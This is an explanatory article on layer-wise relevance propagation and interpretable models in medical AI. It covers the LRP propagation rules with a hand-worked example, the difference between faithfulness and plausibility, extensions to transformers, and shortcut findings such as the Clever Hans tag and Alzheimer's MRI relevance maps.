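# Layer-wise relevance propagation and glass-box models in clinical AI: what they reveal and where they mislead

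## What are relevance maps and glass-box models, and what are they for?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a single case. It starts from the output score and works backward, layer by layer, dividing the score among the inputs. If the input is an image, each pixel gets a share, and a heatmap of those shares is called a relevance map. A glass-box model, such as a small decision tree, is one whose structure and parameters a person can read to see how it reaches a prediction. Both are forms of explainable AI, and both have attracted interest in medicine, where clinicians are accountable for acting on a machine's advice.

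*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Böhle, Eitel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that takes in a brain scan and returns a single figure, an 89% probability of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor can do little with that figure alone. The network trained for the paper classified about 88% of its test scans correctly, so roughly one in eight of its answers was wrong, and a doctor can't tell from the probability which ones. LRP adds a heatmap of the same brain that shows relevance in the hippocampus, a region the disease is known to damage.

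A clinician wants to know whether to believe the output for a particular patient and what to tell that patient. A developer wants to know whether the network responds to the loss of brain tissue or to a shortcut, meaning a cue that correlates with the diagnosis in the available data but is not a sign of the disease. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) traces one such shortcut to the routine step of removing the skull from the image. A regulator wants to know whether the product works as its maker claims and whether the documents allow anyone to check. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) similarly has clinicians judge whether explanations fit clinical reasoning, data scientists judge whether they are technically sound, and regulators judge whether the system is documented well enough to audit.

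### Black boxes and glass boxes

A neural network receives a scan as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel). The network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer, and the last layer outputs a score for each class. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the scores match the labels reasonably well. The network of Böhle and colleagues is convolutional, meaning its early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image. It has two output neurons, one for "healthy" and one for "Alzheimer's disease".

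Anyone with the file can inspect every weight in such a network, but this hardly helps explain its output. There are typically hundreds of thousands of weights, none has a medical meaning of its own, and the non-linear steps make the effect of one voxel depend on the others. *Constructing personalized characterizations of structural brain aberrations in patients with dementia* (2024) contrasts networks that diagnose dementia with those that outline tumours, where a radiologist can compare the outline with the scan. The diagnostic network reduces the whole scan to one number, and the developer, clinician and patient can't see the reasons for it.

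Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. LRP addresses only the complexity, because it needs the model's weights and activations and so cannot be run by an outsider without access to them. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, draws on Jenna Burrell's work to add a third kind of opacity, which comes from a user's lack of technical training. Neither disclosing the model nor providing a heatmap removes this opacity.

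LRP explains a model post hoc, through a separate procedure applied after training. Bach, Binder and colleagues, who introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), read positive relevance as evidence for the class in question and negative relevance as evidence against it. Böhle and colleagues say that LRP addresses the question "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?", whereas gradient methods address which change in the voxels would change the outcome most. Their wording for LRP could be misread as a question about the patient's brain. Rudin points out that an "explanation" in this field concerns how a model works, not how the world works. Relevance in the hippocampus means that the hippocampal voxels contributed to the score. It doesn't show whether this patient's hippocampus has shrunk, which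 has to be measured separately.

Hildt describes a tool for diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults that includes a model people can read directly, a set of if-then rules. Its makers drew the rules from national guidance and interviews with an experienced clinician. A score above the threshold on a standard diagnostic interview gives "yes", and a score below it gives "no". If there are several signs of overlapping conditions, such as bipolar disorder or substance abuse, a higher-priority rule sends the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Doctors can see the threshold and challenge it if they think it is wrong.

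Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable. In the strict sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in reasonable time, and a very deep decision tree may fail that test more badly than a compact neural network. Rudin, who wants high-stakes decisions to rest on interpretable models, also describes interpretability as a spectrum, and claims that interpretable models provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what they compute. This is close to trivially true for a short tree, since the patient's path through the tree is the computation. It is less obvious for models that are only called interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be verified.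 They cite attention mechanisms, a component of many language models, which researchers took to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on it.

An explanation can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, covering the whole model. A relevance map is local. Böhle and colleagues also averaged their maps over groups of patients, but such an average summarizes past cases and does not give the rule the network will use to score the next scan. A small decision tree is itself a global explanation, and one patient's path through it is a local one.

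Medical studies use several other post hoc methods, and a result about one of them does not necessarily apply to LRP. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses gradients, the rates at which the score changes with the activations in the last convolutional layer, to produce a coarse heatmap of important regions. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), gives each input feature an importance value for a particular prediction, using a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result.

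Explanations can also use counterfactuals, examples or concepts instead of maps or scores of the inputs. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have received it on £45,000 (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). An explanation by example shows the known cases that the model represents as most similar to the new one. An explanation by concept tests whether a concept people already use, such as the spiky edge of a lung nodule, affects the score. The method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) does this by collecting images with and without the concept and finding the direction in the network's activations that separates them.

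### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating faithfulness, how closely an explanation matches what the model actually used, from plausibility, how right it looks to a human expert. Writers on the subject often conflate the two. The hippocampus map is plausible, but a neurologist cannot tell whether it is faithful by looking at it, because that would require already understanding the network, which is what the map is meant to help with. Tests of faithfulness have to involve the model, for example by erasing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes.

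A map can have either quality without the other. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026) note that if a network relies on a scanner artefact, a faithful map of it will look wrong to a radiologist, and that this is what makes the map useful. They worry more about a map that highlights the lesion but reflects little of what the model learned, because a radiologist can't tell it from a good one by eye.

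Networks that read brain scans with similar accuracy can rely on different regions, and if they do, faithful explanations of them should differ. Hildt discusses a study in which Shad and colleagues trained three networks to grade dementia from MRI scans. All three exceeded 82% accuracy, but LIME marked partly different brain regions for each. Hildt finds this counterintuitive because one would expect explanations to agree with medical knowledge, and so with one another. That expectation confuses plausibility with faithfulness. The maps alone cannot show whether the networks relied on different regions or LIME, which only approximates them, made an error.

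Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model will probably never be found, because any simplification loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and kind of input.

### Three purposes

People want explanations of medical AI for at least three purposes: finding faults during development, catching wrong outputs at the bedside, and holding developers accountable for harm. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another, because the purposes have different requirements.

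A developer can look through hundreds of maps, notice that relevance repeatedly falls outside the brain, and test whether the model relies on those areas by changing the data and retraining it. The maps only need to suggest what to test, so some can be wrong without doing much harm, as long as someone runs the tests.

A clinician at the bedside has little time and no known answer to check the model's output against. An explanation helps there only if it looks different when the output is wrong, and a faithful explanation may not. Böhle and colleagues note that healthy people also receive some relevance for Alzheimer's disease, because their Alzheimer's scores are usually above zero, so a clinician learns little just from seeing a highlighted region. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text system that highlights random meaningful words when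 its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though every explanation would be false. An experiment can therefore show that doctors do better with heatmaps without showing much about whether the heatmaps describe the network.

Clinicians can also fail by ignoring good advice. Hildt describes a system in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was faster and more sensitive than the human dispatchers. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. Hildt thinks this may partly be because the system gave no reasons for its alerts, but concedes that nobody has studied why the dispatchers disregarded them. The high number of false alarms may also have contributed.

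A heatmap is even less help in holding a developer to account. Wachter and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers have mostly wanted explanations for debugging, whereas lawyers want to know whether a decision was lawful, how to contest it and who is liable. Lipton adds that an explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it makes falsifiable claims and gives that person a way to challenge them. A relevance map of an injured patient's scan shows, at best, which voxels contributed to the score. It doesn't show whether the developer had tested the system on similar patients or knew about a shortcut before selling it. The developer may also produce the map, and Lipton warns that explanations tuned to satisfy an audience can be plausible but misleading, intentionally or not.

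In practice, most of the work has served developers. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (2026), a systematic review, found that every study it included aimed its explanations at technical readers. *Explainability in AI-enabled medical neurotechnology* (2026) describes many current methods as tools for developers who want to improve their systems. Researchers have also rarely checked the quality of explanations. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and one of those used a formal measure of its quality.

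Part of the disagreement over explainable AI in medicine depends on what the explanations are for. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are among the best-known critics, with *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. But *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk by Ghassemi, still recommends explanations for auditing and monitoring systems. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) respond to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. The first item on the CLIX-M checklist is the purpose of the explanation, and Lipton called for much the same in 2016.

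### From MYCIN to relevance propagation

The purposes were mixed from the start. MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise on bacterial infections, stored its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is gram-negative and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by the program's makers, MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command that displayed the rule in use as program code. The group realised that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example. The program asks whether an infection was acquired in hospital, the physician types WHY, and the program prints the rule it is trying to apply,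 with the conditions it has already established. MYCIN could not give the medical reason for a rule. Its makers later listed their motives for explanation as understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion, and a merely plausible explanation could serve at least the last two.

A convolutional network learns its own features from images, so there are no written rules to show a physician who asks why it produced a result. Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in July 2015 to explain the outputs of networks that had already been trained, and tested it on photographs, geometric shapes and handwritten digits. LIME and Grad-CAM followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. When Böhle and colleagues applied LRP to Alzheimer's disease in 2019, they knew of no earlier use of it in classifying disease from structural MRI. The 2015 paper defines LRP by a set of constraints,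 mainly conservation, which requires relevance to sum to the same total at every layer. Any procedure that meets the constraints counts as LRP, so two people can run it on the same network and the same scan and get different maps.

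## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide a prediction among its inputs?

In a linear model, the division is easy because the score is already a weighted sum, f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + b, where b is a constant called the bias. Input i contributes its own term, w_i x_i. For example, an invented risk score adds 2 points for each decade of age above 40 and 10 points if the patient smokes. For a 70-year-old who doesn't smoke, age contributes 6 points and smoking contributes 0, which add up to the patient's score of 6.

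Sensitivity analysis instead measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. In a linear model, this is the input's weight, which is 2 for age and 10 for smoking for every patient. Smoking therefore ranks as more important than age even for someone who has never smoked. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues want relevance to add up to the score, to reflect both the input and how the model uses it, and to have a meaningful sign. The product w_i x_i meets all three conditions, while the weight alone meets none.

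In a linear model, an input's contribution also equals its leave-one-out effect, the change in the output when that input is removed, provided that removing it means setting it to zero. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect as its reference for judging LRP. The contribution depends on which value is coded as zero. If someone recodes the smoking input as 1 for non-smokers and 0 for smokers, and adjusts the weight and bias so that every patient keeps the same score, the 70-year-old's smoking status now contributes −10, offset by a bias of +10.

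A deep network has no such terms to read off, so LRP treats each neuron as a small linear model and divides the score one layer at a time.

### The backward step

Neuron j in one layer has activation a_j, and its connection to neuron k in the next layer has weight w_jk. Neuron j contributes z_jk = a_j w_jk to neuron k. Neuron k adds up these contributions and a bias to get z_k. If the network uses the common ReLU function, which turns negative sums into zero, the activation of neuron k is a_k = max(0, z_k).

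LRP first runs the network forward and stores the activations. It then sets the relevance of one output neuron equal to that neuron's score. Practitioners normally use the score from before the softmax, the final step that converts scores into probabilities, so the inputs' shares add up to this raw score rather than a probability. Any output neuron can be the starting point. If the network is wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest starting from the correct class to see which inputs supported it.

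Each neuron k then splits its relevance R_k into messages to the neurons that feed it. Bach and colleagues impose two requirements: the messages a neuron sends must add up to its relevance, and a neuron's relevance must equal the sum of the messages it receives. Together these conserve total relevance from layer to layer, and so from the output score to the pixels. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in the tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it. Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged. In practice conservation is approximate, because the biases absorb some relevance that is not assigned to any input.

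Conservation only requires the relevance scores to add up to the prediction score, which rules out very little. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two absurd procedures that satisfy it. One spreads the score evenly over all the pixels of every image, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. A map's connection to what the network computed therefore has to come from the propagation rule.

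### Four rules

The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / z_k) R_k

A neuron gets a large share of the relevance if it was strongly active and has a strong connection to a relevant neuron. If neuron j's contribution to neuron k has the opposite sign to k's total input, j's share has the opposite sign to k's relevance, R_k. An input that suppresses a neuron with negative relevance can therefore receive positive relevance.

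LRP-0 becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 has inputs contributing 10 and −9.9, the total is 0.1 and the shares are 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the size of the denominator:

R_j = Σ_k z_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

With ε = 0.1, the shares in this case fall to 50 and −49.5. They now add up to 0.5 because ε has absorbed half the relevance. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all of it. A moderate ε mainly removes relevance from neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory, which leaves a sparser map.

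The gamma rule, which Samek and colleagues credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, increases the weight of supporting contributions. Writing w⁺ for a weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and i for any neuron that feeds k:

R_j = Σ_k a_j (w_jk + γ w_jk⁺) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w_ik⁺) · R_k

At γ = 0 this is LRP-0, and as γ grows the opposing contributions matter less and less.

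The alpha-beta rule handles supporting and opposing contributions separately. With z_jk⁺ and z_jk⁻ for the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and z_k⁺ and z_k⁻ for their totals:

R_j = Σ_k (α z_jk⁺ / z_k⁺ − β z_jk⁻ / z_k⁻) R_k, where α − β = 1

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 sends all the relevance to the supporting neurons, so a map of a positive score contains no negative relevance. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 sends twice the relevance to the supporting neurons and subtracts the excess from the opposing neurons. If a neuron has no opposing neurons, the excess isn't subtracted and the total grows, unless the software treats this case separately. Bach and colleagues originally wrote the rule with a plus sign and the condition α + β = 1, so anyone copying settings from one paper to another has to check which version each paper uses.

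### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases. The inputs are x1 = 2 and x2 = 1.

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) = 3
- h2 = ReLU(2x1 − x2) = 3
- y = 2h1 − h2 = 3

Under LRP-0, h1 and h2 have relevances of 6 and −3, which are their contributions to the output of 3. Neuron h1 received 2 from x1 and 1 from x2, so it passes back 4 to x1 and 2 to x2. Neuron h2 received 4 from x1 and −1 from x2, so it passes back −4 to x1 and 1 to x2. Adding these up, x1 has relevance 0 and x2 has relevance 3.

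The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns no relevance to h2 at the first step, because h2 lowered the output. All 3 units go to h1, which passes 2 to x1 and 1 to x2, so x1 now ranks above x2 instead of below it.

With the epsilon rule and ε = 1, every denominator rises from 3 to 4, so each layer passes on three-quarters of the relevance it receives. The output passes 4.5 to h1 and −2.25 to h2. From these, x1 receives 2.25 − 2.25 = 0 and x2 receives 1.125 + 0.5625 = 1.6875. The ε terms absorb the other 1.3125. This ε is far larger than anyone would use on a neuron of this size, but it makes the loss easy to see.

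| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Epsilon rule, ε = 1 | 0 | 1.6875 | 1.6875 |
| Gamma rule, γ = 1 | 1.52 | 1.48 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Rerunning the network with one input set to zero gives that input's leave-one-out effect. Setting x1 to zero makes h1 1, h2 0 and the output 2, a drop of 1. Setting x2 to zero makes h1 2, h2 4 and the output 0, a drop of 3. The effects add up to 4 but the score is 3, so no rule that conserves relevance could reproduce them.

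LRP-0 ranks the inputs correctly here. Its zero for x1 means that small changes in x1 don't affect the output while both hidden neurons are active, since y = 2(x1 + x2) − (2x1 − x2) = 3x2. Removing x1 entirely does affect the output, because it switches h2 off and changes the formula. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 identifies the inputs that fed the supporting neuron but leaves out the fact that x1 fed the opposing neuron just as strongly. It therefore ranks x1 above x2, even though removing x2 lowers the output three times as much.

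### Why practitioners mix rules

LRP-0 produces noisy maps in deep networks, even though it appears better in this example. In a ReLU network it gives the same result as multiplying each input by its gradient, and in deep networks the gradient changes erratically from one input to the next, a problem known as shattered gradients. Samek and colleagues would reserve LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a convolutional network.

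One recommended approach uses the epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output and the topmost convolutional layers, and the gamma rule or the alpha-beta rule for the lower convolutional layers. So many non-linear steps lie above these lower layers that the positive and negative effects of an individual pixel are hard to separate. The recommendation therefore treats it as more practical to assign relevance to groups of pixels by favouring positive contributions.

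The first layer needs its own rule because the hidden-layer rules assume inputs that are zero or positive, and pixel values can be negative. LRP-0 also gives no relevance to a pixel with the value zero, even if the network responded to that pixel being dark. For pixels with a known range, from a lowest value l to a highest value h, another rule replaces the contribution x_i w_ij with x_i w_ij − l w_ij⁺ − h w_ij⁻. A black pixel can then receive relevance if a brighter one would have lowered the neuron's activation. The "flat" rule instead spreads relevance evenly over a neuron's inputs, which loses detail within the region the neuron covers.

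The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues offers some evidence for favouring positive contributions. They moved a "2" gradually across the input image of a network that reads handwritten digits. The relevance of each quarter of the image changed abruptly under gradient-based methods and fairly smoothly under LRP rules that favour positive contributions. They also blacked out small patches in order of relevance, a test called pixel-flipping, and the score fell faster with the LRP ordering than with the gradient-based ones. The evidence comes from developers of LRP and covers one small network, and they acknowledge that the pixel-flipping result depends partly on how the patches are removed.

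No choice of rules is best for every network. According to the same tutorial, α = 2 with β = 1 worked well on one image network, CaffeNet, but α = 1 with β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Samek and colleagues find the α = 1 rule somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers, but they used it in every layer of the image part of a network that answers questions about pictures, because it had beaten a mixture of rules in earlier tests. They suggest trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best on an objective measure. That is reasonable if the measure involves the network, as pixel-flipping does. If developers instead keep the combination whose maps look most sensible to a doctor, they are selecting for plausibility, and the chosen maps may hide a network's reliance on a shortcut.

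### Deep Taylor decomposition

The rules in the 2015 paper by Bach and colleagues satisfied conservation and worked well in tests, but the choice among them was mostly heuristic. Montavon and colleagues proposed deep Taylor decomposition later that year to give the rules a theoretical basis.

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by a linear one around a reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i)

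If the reference point is a root, meaning that f(x̃) = 0, the terms of the sum divide the score among the inputs. For a network that detects buildings, a good root would be the same photograph with the building blurred out and the trees and sky unchanged. The terms would then measure what the building added to the score.

Taylor decomposition works badly when applied to a whole deep network. Finding a suitable root takes a slow search that may fail, and the root may be an image unlike any in the training data. The gradients are noisy. Some functions also have no useful first-order terms, such as the product of two inputs near zero, which depends on them only jointly.

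Deep Taylor decomposition does a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron. It assumes that the relevance of neuron k is its activation times a constant, R_k = a_k c_k. As a function of the activations in the layer below, R_k is then a ReLU neuron with rescaled weights. A ReLU neuron is linear wherever it is active, so the expansion has no higher-order error there.

Different reference points give different rules. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 comes from lowering only the activations that support the neuron until the neuron's value reaches zero. In the worked example, h1 falls from 3 to 1.5 while h2 stays at 3, which makes 2h1 − h2 zero. Multiplying the fall of 1.5 by h1's weight of 2 gives h1 all 3 units of relevance. LRP-0 corresponds to a reference point with every activation close to zero. Samek and colleagues consider that point too far from the actual input and say this brings irrelevant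 factors into the map. The epsilon rule scales the activations by ε/(a_k + ε), which is a quarter in the example. The neuron then still has a quarter of its value, and the rule absorbs that part.

The approximation is to treat c_k as constant. It is constant at the output, where relevance is the score. One layer down, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives h1 a relevance of 3. The activation of h1 is also 3, so c is 1 and the theory models the relevance of h1 as x1 + x2. But under this rule the relevance of h1 is the whole output, which is 3x2 near this input. Both functions equal 3 at this input, but only x1 + x2 depends on x1. x1 gets a relevance of 2 because the expansion is applied to x1 + x2, for which it is exact and gives (2, 1).

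The usual defence is that c_k depends on any single activation only through two nested sums, which dilute the dependence. Two hidden neurons are about the least favourable case for that argument, and a layer with hundreds may do much better. Still, the argument only gives a reason to expect a small error and doesn't bound it. The derivation in the tutorial also requires biases that are zero or negative, and the alpha-beta rules with β above zero fall outside the framework. Deep Taylor decomposition shows what a rule assumes about the reference point, but it doesn't establish that the resulting map is faithful.

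### Extending the rules to transformers

The rules so far assume that a neuron's weights are fixed after training. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many recent image models, some of the weights depend on the input. A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image. In an attention layer, the output for token j is a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens:

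o_j = Σ_i A_ji v_i

The value vector v_i carries the content of token i, and the attention weight A_ji determines how much of that content reaches token j. The network computes these weights by comparing a "query" vector from token j with a "key" vector from each token, then applying a softmax so that the weights add up to 1. An LRP rule must specify how to divide relevance between the content and the attention weight.

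The same problem had come up with LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, in which a "gate" multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes. Researchers tried giving all the relevance to the signal, splitting it equally between the signal and the gate, and splitting it in proportion to their values. Samek and colleagues report that giving it all to the signal clearly worked best on standard LSTMs.

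In *XAI for Transformers* (2022), Ali, Schnake and colleagues made the corresponding choice for attention. They first showed that multiplying inputs by gradients breaks conservation in transformers, most severely in LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the mean from a set of activations and divides by roughly their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations barely changes the result, so their contributions nearly cancel. The fraction of relevance that survives is 1 − Var/(Var + ε), where Var is the variance and ε is here a small constant inside LayerNorm. If ε is a thousandth of the variance, about 0.1% of the relevance survives.

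To fix this, Ali and colleagues hold both the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor fixed while computing the explanation. Each step is then linear, so the basic rule applies. A programmer only has to block the gradient at those two places and multiply inputs by gradients as before. Later papers call this method CP-LRP. Ali and colleagues tried it on tasks that included film reviews, tweets and molecules, and it did better than existing methods on most of them. However, it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, so a token that mattered only because it directed attention to another token gets no credit.

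Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. Each product A_ji v_i gets its proportional share of the relevance of o_j, and the rule gives half of that share to the weight and half to the value. The weight's half then goes back through the softmax. If Z_i is the matching score that produced weight A_i, its relevance is

R(Z_i) = Z_i · (R(A_i) − A_i Σ_m R(A_m))

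and the rule splits this equally between the query and the key. The softmax formula comes from a Taylor expansion at the observed scores. You and colleagues point out that it can fail when the scores are large but similar. The attention weights are then nearly equal and the local slope carries little information, although removing one token could change the output considerably. The formula can also lose relevance: if all the matching scores are equal, the shares add up to zero whatever amount came in.

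Achtibat et al. report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. You et al. compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on a BERT language model they had trained to classify sentiment. AttnLRP did better on tests that insert or delete inputs in order of relevance, while CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out effects. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and late layers, and AttnLRP's treatment of products could be more useful in the early ones. You et al. also proved that AttnLRP can give different maps for networks that compute the same function.

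*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules inside the attention blocks but not in the blocks of ordinary neurons between them. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing methods ignore positional encoding, the part of the input that marks each token's position, and so violate conservation. A paper that reports "LRP" on a transformer is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the version used.

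### Relevance through a single neuron

An ordinary relevance map adds up all the relevance that reaches each input, so it can hide large effects that cancel. In the worked example, LRP-0 gives x1 a relevance of 0. The relevance passing through h1 alone is (4, 2), and the relevance passing through h2 alone is (−4, 1), so the zero for x1 is the sum of 4 and −4.

The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues describes this kind of filtering by neuron or by feature map, the set of neurons that apply one learned filter across an image. Concept relevance propagation builds on this idea by restricting the backward pass to one hidden unit or group of units that stands for a concept, which produces a separate map for each concept. A researcher could in principle see that one unit responded to the edge of a lesion and another to a ruler next to it, even if the combined map showed a single bright area.

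The units have no names, so someone has to work out what each one represents, for instance by looking at the images for which it matters most. Another way is activation maximization, which searches for the input that activates a unit most strongly. The documentation for LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, recommends combining this search with the relevance scores, which the backward pass produces for every neuron. A unit's label is a human interpretation and has to be tested separately from the calculated relevance, because a unit labelled "lesion edge" may respond to any sharp boundary.

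### What it takes to run LRP

LRP needs access to the network's internals, so a hospital that can only send scans to a vendor's server and get scores back can't run it. The hospital could still measure leave-one-out effects.

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes little computation. For the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the tutorial's procedure has four steps per layer: running the layer forward with its negative weights and biases set to zero, dividing the relevance by the result, passing the quotient backward through the same weights, and multiplying by the activations. The whole map takes about as much computation as one backward pass, which training uses to get gradients. Samek and colleagues say that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of maps a second. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the network for each input, which means more than 50,000 runs for a modest image of 224 by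 224 pixels.

The rules also have to be adapted to the network's architecture. Batch normalization, a rescaling step common in image networks, has to be merged into the neighbouring layer before LRP is applied. Pooling layers, which summarize a group of neurons by their maximum or average, also need a rule for dividing relevance. For maximum pooling, Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the most active neuron, while Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide it in proportion to activation. The tutorial even advises choosing a network that suits LRP, with few fully connected layers and no positive biases, and training a new one if necessary. Developers can follow this advice when they design a network, but auditors have to take the network as it is.

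Recent software is meant to reduce this work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) notes that LXT needs a modified copy of each model it supports. The paper introduces DynamicLRP, which instead attaches rules to the elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which all architectures are built. Rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for images, text and audio.

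The main technical obstacle was that deep-learning software stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers added, so the software discards them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division until it has recovered the missing values from further down the network. On a vision transformer, it matched AttnLRP in a pixel-removal test and ran faster, processing 9.7 images a second compared with 6.0. However, it used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, while AttnLRP used just under 1.

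Even when every operation has a rule, some of the rules may be wrong. For sums, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute sizes. If a program computed the output of the worked example by adding 6 and −3, this rule would give the two terms relevances of 2 and 1, whereas LRP-0 gives them 6 and −3. The −3 would seem to have raised the score, although it lowered it.

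## What has relevance propagation shown about medical models?

The best-known discovery made with LRP concerns photographs of horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier that LRP can also explain, on a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. Both recognised horses well on test pictures. The network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Test accuracy couldn't reveal the problem because the test pictures had the same tags.

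The team then edited the pictures to test whether the tag highlighted by the maps could change the models' answers. Removing the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's horse score but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from car to horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from people nearby.

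The neural network also used a shortcut, which the team missed when they looked through its relevance maps by eye. They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. One group of maps showed relevance on the mostly plain blue padding added to make aeroplane pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

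### Alzheimer's disease and multiple sclerosis

Böhle and colleagues used 969 scans of 193 patients and 151 healthy people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large research database. They kept each person's scans in the same part of the data, so nobody appeared in both training and testing. The test set had 172 scans of 30 patients and 30 healthy people. Most of the analysis used the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

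To avoid judging the maps by eye, Böhle and colleagues laid a brain atlas over them and added up the relevance in each region. The totals mostly reflected the size of the region, so they also calculated relevance per voxel and the ratio of each region's relevance to that of the average healthy person. This ratio was highest in parts of the temporal lobe, including the hippocampus and amygdala, which Alzheimer's disease is known to damage. The maps varied a lot between patients. Among patients with Alzheimer's scores above 90%, one of the two most different maps had relevance mainly in the temporal lobe and the other largely in frontal areas. They suggest that such differences might correspond to stages or subtypes of the disease, but leave this to future work.

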